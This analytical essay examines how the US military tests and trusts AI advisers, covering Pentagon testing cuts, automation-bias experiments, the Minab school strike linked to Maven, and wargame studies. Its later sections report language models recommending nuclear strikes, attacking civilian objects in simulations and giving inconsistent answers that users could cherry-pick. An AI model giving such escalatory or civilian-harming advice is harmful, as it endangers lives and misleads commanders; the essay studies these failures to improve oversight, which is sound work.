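American policy has left less time and fewer people for testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees tests of whether equipment works in realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office had seven days to carry out the cut and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

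The January 2026 AI strategy then introduced the 30-day target for new models and created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on June 5, called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeated the one-month timetable. One of the memorandum's four pillars was assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum identified no office to provide that assurance and no money to pay for it.

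The department has a serious argument for hurrying. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and a language model may have had several successors by then. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported approval in under six months. A process that always approves obsolete software protects nobody from the software's faults, because people use the old tools or bypass the process. War on the Rocks (2025) likewise describes a purchasing system that often took years to turn an idea into a fielded product, but adds that troops will need to trust the new tools in combat. Hegseth's order justified the cuts to the test office by calling some of its functions redundant.

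Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but object that waiving tests does not make the department able to carry them out. The department is short of engineers, computing power and usable data. It relies on benchmarks provided by suppliers, who have an obvious interest in the results. Its Responsible AI Office had begun building better tests in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but as of August none existed and all three deadlines had passed.

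Khlaaf similarly criticized the Pentagon's contracts with four makers of frontier models. In remarks on the AI Now Institute's website, Khlaaf said that proper testing takes much longer than the department had allowed, and that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Experimental uses might not need it, Khlaaf added, but the department had announced these contracts as a way to address critical national security challenges. The suppliers' own tests are no substitute for independent assessment because, according to Opinio Juris, the companies set most of their own safety standards.

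Whether 30 days is too short depends on the task. Software can check 3,000 detections against labelled pictures in a few hours. If an officer must spend ten minutes reading each answer, 3,000 answers take 500 hours. Ten officers could do that in a little over six working days, but 30,000 answers would take them about three months. The deadline therefore leaves time for a respectable test of many routine jobs, provided that the ten officers and the test questions are available, and the staff cuts may do more harm than the deadline.

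The most recent public test of Maven illustrates how small a useful test can be. In 2024 the XVIII Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. About 51 pictures each for Maven and the analysts would be enough to detect a gap that wide, according to the formula used earlier to compare two campaign plans. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed since, and that nobody inside or outside it knows how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

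Kane and Chaudhry also recall that American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three people. They take this as a warning about less mature software, which is fair. But the Patriot was a narrow system with decades of testing behind it, and that testing didn't protect the aircrews once its assumptions stopped holding.

### Approving one task at a time

Probasco and colleagues accept language models for decision support in principle, provided that armed forces restrict each one to a defined set of tested tasks. An army might approve a frozen model for summarising supply reports but not for judging the enemy's intentions. Testers could then draw 3,000 old supply reports at random, compare the model's summaries with the originals, and put a bound on the failure rate for that task.

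A headquarters that wanted approval for 50 tasks, each with a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, would need 150,000 trials without a failure, and would have to repeat them after each update. It would probably approve ten tasks properly and leave the rest unapproved, losing some of the flexibility that made a general model attractive.

An officer can still ask a general AI system about a task it was not approved for. A filter could block such requests, but it would also make mistakes and need its own test. For example, if the system is approved only for summarising, "Summarise these supply reports and say where the enemy is likely to attack our supply lines" combines a permitted request with a forbidden one.

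Kane and Chaudhry want to separate security approval from performance approval. Security reviewers assess whether the software would endanger the network it runs on, and could give a new model provisional permission within weeks while they keep monitoring it. Performance testers assess whether the model does what its supplier promises and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry would keep every model out of targeting cells until testers had compared its accuracy with that of human analysts. Independent centres at universities and federally funded laboratories would run the performance tests, repeat them for each version, and measure how carefully officers check the model's output when working at wartime speed.

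This seems the most practical of the proposals, because it removes a delay that does little to improve accuracy and keeps the test that matters most for targeting. It would work less well for campaign plans, because an independent laboratory is no better placed than the Pentagon to know the right answer.

### Testing after fielding

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief wants testing to continue for as long as a system is in use. The former chief doubts that every update can go back to a central test facility during a war, so units might instead have their own qualified testers.

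Testers in a unit would see the inputs its software receives in use, including this month's decoys and the local spelling of village names, so their sample would represent real use better than any sample a central laboratory could collect in advance. They would also catch large changes quickly. If an update raised the failure rate to 5 percent and a tester checked 20 answers a day, the tester would have a 64 percent chance of finding a failure on the first day and a 95 percent chance within three days.

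Rare failures would take much longer to find. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 answers, testing 20 answers a day would take 150 days to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model. Meanwhile, the unit would have been acting on the other answers. Continuous testing limits how long a fault lasts, but it is a poor substitute for testing before use when one mistake could start a war.

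### Safety cases

Matlin and Riedl are among the researchers who demand safety cases for military AI. A safety case is an argument that can draw on design limits and working procedures as well as test results, so it is useful where trials alone cannot meet the standard.

For a supply assistant, the main claim might be that no more than one request in 1,000 will leave an artillery battery short of shells. The evidence could be a test on 3,000 past requests from different units and seasons, a program that checks each number against the stock database, and a record showing that the model, its instructions and its settings have not changed since the test. A reviewer could challenge any part of this, for example by pointing out that all the past requests came from peacetime exercises.

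A safety case for a crisis adviser would rest on much weaker evidence. Twenty exercises without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 14 percent. The participants knew they were in exercises, the model may have recognised them as exercises too, and the judges may have disagreed about which advice was good. Recording these limits in the safety case makes the person who signs the approval consider how weak the evidence is, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

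Developers usually write safety cases to get approval, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook problems. Some safety engineers also complain that AI companies now use the term "safety case" for documents that would not satisfy a regulator in other dangerous industries. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse approval would help with both problems, but in the Pentagon that reviewer would need the kind of staff the department has been cutting.

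Where test results are weak, a safety case for an AI adviser will usually rely on the officer who reads the advice and can reject it. The officer's checking is then part of the system, and its failure rate must also be measured. If a crisis adviser gives bad advice 14 percent of the time and the officer catches half of it, bad advice will still lead to a bad decision about one time in 14.

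## When should commanders trust the advice?

If a safety case depends on the officer who reads the advice, it also depends on how that officer decides what to believe. Trust is the officer's willingness to act on advice without checking all of it. Trustworthiness is how often the adviser is right on the task at hand. An officer may trust a tank detector because its display looks professional, or distrust it because last year's version was bad, but neither is strong evidence of how well the current version finds tanks.

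Officers can over-rely on a system by accepting wrong advice, which automation bias encourages, or under-rely on it by rejecting good advice. Under-reliance can be just as deadly, since an officer who dismisses a correct warning that a convoy is carrying refugees may kill as many people as one who believes a false report that it is carrying rockets. An officer with calibrated trust might accept a detector's labels in clear weather but check them in fog, or use a language model to find reports but not to infer the enemy's intentions.

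### Trust without feedback

To calibrate their trust, officers have to find out which recommendations were wrong. Suppose an officer approves 50 nominated targets a day, and one of them, or 2 percent, is a mistake. If nobody reports back on the strikes, after a month the officer will have approved 1,500 targets without hearing of any errors. By the formula for clean trials, 1,500 real successes would put the error rate below 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. The officer's growing confidence would be reasonable if someone had checked the strikes and found no mistakes.

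Officers learn even less from the nominations they reject. When an officer turns down a building that the system nominated as a barracks, usually nobody checks whether it was one, so an officer who is too suspicious of the system may never realize it.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing routines can make the same mistakes faster.

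Quick feedback favours narrow systems on some tasks, since officers can often check a detector's label within a day but rarely learn so soon whether a language model's assessment of the enemy's intentions was correct.

### What the experiments tested

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Describing the adviser as tested or highly competent also affected how people responded.

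Horowitz and Kahn's result is a good reason to test officers' reliance on AI after a short course, and not just their knowledge. It does not show that the course would make officers too trusting, because they did not assign people to learn about AI, and those who had picked up a little may have differed in other ways.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at that college and the Naval War College in October 2023, and reported the results in *Trust but Verify* (2024). The officers read descriptions of imaginary AI technologies whose features varied at random. They placed more trust in technologies that were precise, non-lethal and under human supervision, and in those that protected civilians and their own troops. These criteria are sensible, but the survey only recorded what officers said they would trust. It didn't test whether they would catch a wrong recommendation.

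Neither study tested a general system. Identifying aircraft is a narrow task, and Lushenko's officers judged descriptions of technologies without taking advice from a language model. The best evidence about fluent advice comes from civilian experiments:

- Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.
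- Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated how often a language model was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.
- Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

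So fluent explanations can raise reliance without raising accuracy, at least among civilians answering questions with known answers. The same studies suggest that a planning tool could address this by linking each claim to its source report and by using wording that reflects the model's confidence. Such wording helped people in the Steyvers experiments tell right answers from wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that senior people may have the opposite problem, under-reliance. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) cites a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic. Hill and Blair worry about the delay, but it was under-reliance only if the advice was good, and nobody knows what the right decisions in such a crisis would be.

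### Twenty mistakes in a thousand

The quality of the review can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day of the Iran campaign, and 2 percent are wrong. The table shows how many mistakes get past the reviewers. In the last row, the software's error rate is 1 percent instead of 2.

| Wrong nominations in 1,000 | Share the reviewers catch | Mistakes that get through |
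|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 |

More mistakes get through when careless reviewers check the better software (six) than when careful reviewers check the worse software (four). Reviewers could easily become careless with the better software, because people tend to check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong.

Reviewers need to approve correct nominations as well as catch mistaken ones. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are mistaken, anyone could catch all 20 by rejecting all 1,000. If reviewers also reject 5 percent of the 980 correct nominations, the army loses 49 good targets. A commander therefore needs to know how often reviewers reject mistaken nominations and how often they reject correct ones, but can't learn either rate from ordinary operations.

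An army could measure how well its reviewers catch bad advice by planting mistakes. Airport security services do something similar when they use software to add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener afterwards. A targeting staff could mix a few false nominations with the real ones, with a safeguard that removes them before anyone can order a strike. This would give reviewers feedback they seldom get in war. The method works best for narrow tasks, because a tester can easily mislabel a warehouse but would struggle to write a campaign plan that every expert agrees is bad.

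The calculation also assumes that reviewers can spot a mistake. They may not be able to if they have the same wrong information as the software.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) gives details from the report of a UN fact-finding mission, which counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit downstairs. Children had moved to the floor above, and many died when the second hit that floor.

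Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, and about 120 were children. The Associated Press reported in September that there was still no final count (published in Gulf News as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons specialists identified them as Tomahawks, and Just Security says the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate them. The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. In June President Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

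Satellite pictures show that the school was inside the naval compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A separate entrance, a playground and sports markings were visible years before the attack.

### What unnamed officials have described

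The rest of the story comes mostly from people who spoke to journalists about an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by late November. They agree on the main point, that American records still listed the school as a military building. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated data.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times account of how the record went uncorrected. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The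 imagery they used was seven years old, according to the New York Times.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the main findings of a Bloomberg investigation, published in September, that describes what Maven did with the record. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes.

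Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. The accounts are compatible if Maven passed on an old mistake and people believed it. But Semafor adds that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. In that case, telling reviewers to check more carefully, the usual remedy for automation bias, would probably have failed. They needed a recent photograph to compare with the old one, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

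The language model seems to have played a small part. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI was involved.

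### The missing reviewers

A team of specialists in civilian harm might have noticed the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg reported that no such specialists assessed the school before the strike, and linked this to the staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

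Nobody can be sure that a full team would have caught the mistake. There were 1,000 targets on the first day, so ten people would have had 100 each to examine, while one person would have had all of them. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year, though they did not say this about Minab specifically.

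The cuts also reduced feedback. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key staff and scrapped a records database. Officers began to receive far more recommendations just as the Pentagon was losing the people and records that could have shown them which ones were wrong.

### Who approved the strike

Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike a target. The Pentagon has not published an account of who approved this strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person made the final decision. This was his opinion, though it fits both the doctrine and Bloomberg's description of Maven as advising people.

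It is also unclear how closely anyone checked the target. Doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

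The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. In its view, the failure to update the database and confirm that the building was a military target went beyond negligence, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted "recklessly". The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them. But if the mission is right, an officer's trust in the database is no defence, because someone had a duty to test it.

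In October Representative Jason Crow asked when the Pentagon would release its inquiry. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. Those elections have passed, and officers who use Maven elsewhere and everyone outside the military still have no official explanation of what went wrong.

### Would a narrow system have done better?

A narrow ranking tool probably would not have prevented the mistake if it had received the same record. It would have nominated the site as an IRGC facility beside a naval base. A language model would have described the same facility more fluently. The mistake happened before either kind of system became involved, and nothing published so far shows that a general model made it worse.

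Two narrow checks might have prevented it. A simple rule could have flagged any target whose newest photograph was more than a year old. An image program that compares old and new satellite pictures could have marked the wall and the playground. Testers could measure how well each check works, as Khlaaf would want.

A general model might have helped in a different way, by connecting the analyst's 2019 note or public information about the school with the target list. But to read the note, it would have needed access to the tool that held it. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they would like software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Either kind of system could do that, and a narrow one would probably be easier to test. A general model would have more of an advantage in spotting warning signs that nobody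 had thought to write a rule for.

People would still have to check the flagged targets. If 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets had old photographs and each took an analyst an hour to check, ten analysts would need 30 hours. That is a long time on the eve of a war, but very little compared with the seven years since the last picture. The speed of the campaign is therefore a weaker excuse here than it would be for a moving lorry, because the school was a fixed building that the military had already reviewed several times.

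Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help a good deal if the software compares each record with something independent, such as a new photograph. If it uses the same database as Maven, it will confirm the same mistakes. Central Command also needs to know how often the new checks miss errors. Minab is a poor guide to that, since the world learned about the mistake because so many children died. If the database had mislabelled an empty warehouse, the strike would probably have counted as a success.

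### Good advice that looks wrong

The recommendation at Minab looked right but was wrong. A commander may also receive good advice that looks like a mistake. Hill, of the Army War College, and Blair, an officer at Army Cyber Command, compare this to Ulysses S. Grant's plan to take Vicksburg in 1863. Grant proposed to abandon his supply lines and march between two enemy forces. William Tecumseh Sherman, an excellent general, thought the plan was reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

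Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce plans like Grant's, and argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand at first. They also doubt that explanations will help, because the system may offer a comforting story that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Commanders who accept only the advice they understand give up much of the advantage of a general system, and may lose to an enemy who accepts more. But to act on advice they don't understand, they need some other reason to believe it.

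Creativity and obscurity are less closely linked than Hill and Blair suggest, since some excellent ideas are obvious once somebody has stated them. But commanders still face the dilemma when a plan stays puzzling. Such plans also look better in hindsight than they are, because people remember successes like Vicksburg more than strange plans that failed.

Suppose that, of every 100 plans a system proposes, five look strange because they are mistaken and two look strange because they are brilliant. A strange plan then has a two in seven chance of being brilliant, and a cautious commander would reject it. With a better system, one might be mistaken and four brilliant, so rejecting them all would mean losing four brilliant plans to avoid one mistaken one. To find out which system it has, the army needs a record of how strange plans turned out, which it can't get if its commanders reject every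 strange plan.

Hill and Blair propose replacing explanation with cross-checking. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed. If they disagreed, people would investigate. Hill and Blair base this on field artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations of the aim match.

Artillery is a favourable example because the calculations rest on well-understood physics and an observer can see where the shell lands. But five AI systems reading the same database would have agreed that the school in Minab belonged to the IRGC. Cross-checking would also tend to filter out brilliant plans. If one system proposed Grant's march and four proposed something conventional, the disagreement would send the plan to a human reviewer, who might well object, as Sherman did.

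Having other AI systems look for flaws in a strange plan may work better than seeing whether they come up with the same plan themselves. Mathematicians can accept a proof that no person would have found, because they can check each step without knowing how anyone thought of it. A military plan can't be checked as completely, but staff can often identify the assumptions it depends on and test some of them with little effort.

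Grant tested by accident whether his army could live off the land. In December 1862 Confederate cavalry destroyed his supply depot at Holly Springs, and his army had to feed itself from the Mississippi countryside. Grant wrote in his memoirs that he was amazed at how much food it provided, and that he used the lesson later in the campaign. An officer who can't follow an AI's reasoning could ask for a similar trial of its advice, for example by sending one company down a road before committing the brigade. Such a trial isn't possible when a plan depends on surprise, or on how an enemy government will react to a single strike. The officer then has only the system's record on other problems to go by, and that record may contain no similar case.

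## Which kind of system makes escalation likelier?

In a crisis between two armed states, bad advice can do most of its damage through the response it provokes from the other side. AI could make such escalation more likely in three ways, which involve different kinds of systems.

| Route | What happens | Systems mainly involved |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A detector reports an attack that is not happening, and a government responds | Narrow |
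| Lost time | Faster software leaves neither side long enough to find out what the other meant | Narrow and general |
| Advice that favours force | A model recommends a strike where a protest or a pause would have done | General |

The division is rough, because both routes can be involved in the same incident. For example, an officer who receives a false alarm may ask a language model how to respond to it.

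### Petrov's alarm

In September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, doubted that an American attack would consist of only five, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He decided the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

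Arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percent. The detector is right on 9,999 days out of 10,000, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

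| Change | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The detector catches every attack | 1% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 9% |
| A second, independent detector also gives the alarm | 99% |
| The alarm comes in a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000 | 91% |

The second detector helps this much only if it fails independently, which two satellites watching the same sunlit clouds may not do.

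The last row is the most worrying. The detector's error rates are the same as before, and only the estimated likelihood of an attack has changed. That estimate depends on reading the enemy's intentions, which a staff might ask a general model to do. If the model overstates the enemy's hostility, a routine false alarm will look like a near-certain attack.

Petrov's other clue was the number of missiles. A detector can count five missiles, but someone else has to recognise that a nuclear war is unlikely to start with so few. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, but half of all false alarms would show so few, seeing only five cuts the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50, to about one in 5,000.

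Messmer thinks AI could make early warning safer by recognising patterns faster and giving leaders more time to decide. It could also make false alarms harder to question, because an operator often can't find out why a neural network reached its answer. Training is difficult because there is little data from nuclear crises, and testing is slow. Showing that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 10,000 would take 30,000 days without one, or 82 years, by the formula for clean trials.

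### Lost time

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could speed up escalation spirals and overwhelm leaders with information. In a spiral, each side mistakes the other's precautions for threats and responds with precautions of its own.

Suppose a patrol crosses a border by mistake, and its government needs six hours to find out and apologise. If each side takes eight hours to decide on a response, the apology arrives before the first reprisal. If software cuts each decision to half an hour, the two sides will have made 12 moves between them by the time the apology arrives, and the original incident will no longer matter.

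Narrow and general systems can both save those hours. A detector finds targets sooner, a scheduling program assigns aircraft to them sooner, and a language model writes up the options sooner. Elbaum and Panter (2025) otherwise favour using language models, but they point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that leaders in a crisis often need to slow a problem down so that tempers can cool.

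Leaders can use the time that software saves to think instead of acting sooner. If a warning takes ten minutes less to assess, the president can have ten more minutes to decide, as long as nobody brings the deadline forward. An army can protect that time with rules, such as a minimum wait before any strike that crosses a border, whichever kind of system it uses. But each side will be afraid of waiting while the other doesn't.

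### War games played by language models

Most of the evidence about advice comes from games in which language models make a country's decisions.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All the countries in a game used the same model. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, running ten games per model from each starting point: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

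"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action in its simulations, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two simulated weeks. The counts of nuclear strikes are more useful than the scores, which are hard to interpret because 30 peace offers would cancel out one strike. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 percent, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

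*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, faced a crisis near Taiwan involving an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. Each team advised the president first on the rules for opening fire, and then on what to do after a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models simulated teams playing the same game.

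GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting. Adding the president's priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions made it more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

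Those models are long out of date. Two studies from 2025 looked at narrower questions. Elbaum and Panter repeated the calm version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried to make it less aggressive. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Separately, telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 percent and reduced nuclear strikes from about six in ten games to none.

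Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their result shows that much of the escalation was easy to remove with calmer instructions. But they tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so those instructions may have made the model worse at defending a country. A hurried staff can also leave such instructions out.

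*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models choose targets once fighting has begun. In 90 simulated conflicts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 0.90. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a model that passes a test on its first answer may select more harmful strikes later in a long conversation.

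### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Sometimes an accident made a nuclear-level action more escalatory than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

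Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes short of all-out nuclear war, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Eight of the 30 actions involved backing down in some way, and no model chose any of them.

Payne's 95 percent figure is the share of games with at least one action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher levels are threats, so a few of these games may have involved no nuclear explosion. The share of games can also be much higher than the share of choices. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, or 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being an action at or above that level, about 97 percent of games would include at least one.

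GPT-5.2 crossed the line in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was losing at the last turn and chose a nuclear strike because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But a tester who had used only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 the most cautious of the three. Real crises have many deadlines, and faster software may create more.

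### One hundred and fifty-one questions

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026) describes a much larger test, with a design closer to how a staff might use a model. The company built the benchmark with researchers at CSIS. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crisis escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and eight leading models gave about 380,000 responses.

On the escalation questions, the most aggressive models recommended a nuclear option about 23 percent of the time and the least aggressive about 8 percent. The choice of supplier can therefore nearly triple the rate. Scale AI reports no human answers to the same questions, so these figures can't show whether either rate is too high.

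The answers were also unstable. When the testers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave five identical answers for only 43 percent of questions on average, ranging from 25 percent for the least consistent model to 72 percent for the most consistent. An impatient officer could therefore keep asking until the model gives the answer they want. If a model recommends a nuclear option in 8 percent of independent attempts at a question, someone who asks 20 times has an 81 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, and can then show the commander only that answer.

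Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that pressed for a nuclear strike changed the rate by 8 percentage points at most. The gap may reflect prejudice or real differences in the countries' situations, and Scale AI says the benchmark can't show which. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark tested older models on other kinds of escalation, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that a model's bias will stay the same across tasks or versions.

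### Why do the models escalate?

The cause of the escalation affects what an army can do about it. If the cause is the text that models learn from, every general model will probably share the problem. If the cause is the wargame, staff can do a lot to reduce escalation by changing what they ask the model for. If the cause differs from model to model, the army can buy a different one.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute models' tendency to escalate to the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war early or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their threats being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and what they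 say there is not in the training data.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Touchent tried Japanese to see whether a language's cultural associations could strengthen restraint, but the switch had no such effect on most of the models. The training text also can't be the whole explanation, because programs far narrower than a language model escalated in war games long before computers learned from text. Lamparth and colleagues recall that when the US military replaced human players with computer models in early games, play became more "rational" and nuclear use became more frequent.

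In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that escalation comes from how the game is set up. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When both sides set their own aims, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

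League and Dawson's players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered, and they ran each case only a few times. Comparing the results narrows down the possible explanations a little.

| | Players choose from a menu | Players write their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own aims | Not tested in these studies | League and Dawson: no war in either case |
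| The game supplies aims | Payne: nuclear use in nearly every game. Rivera and colleagues: rare in most models | League and Dawson: nuclear use |

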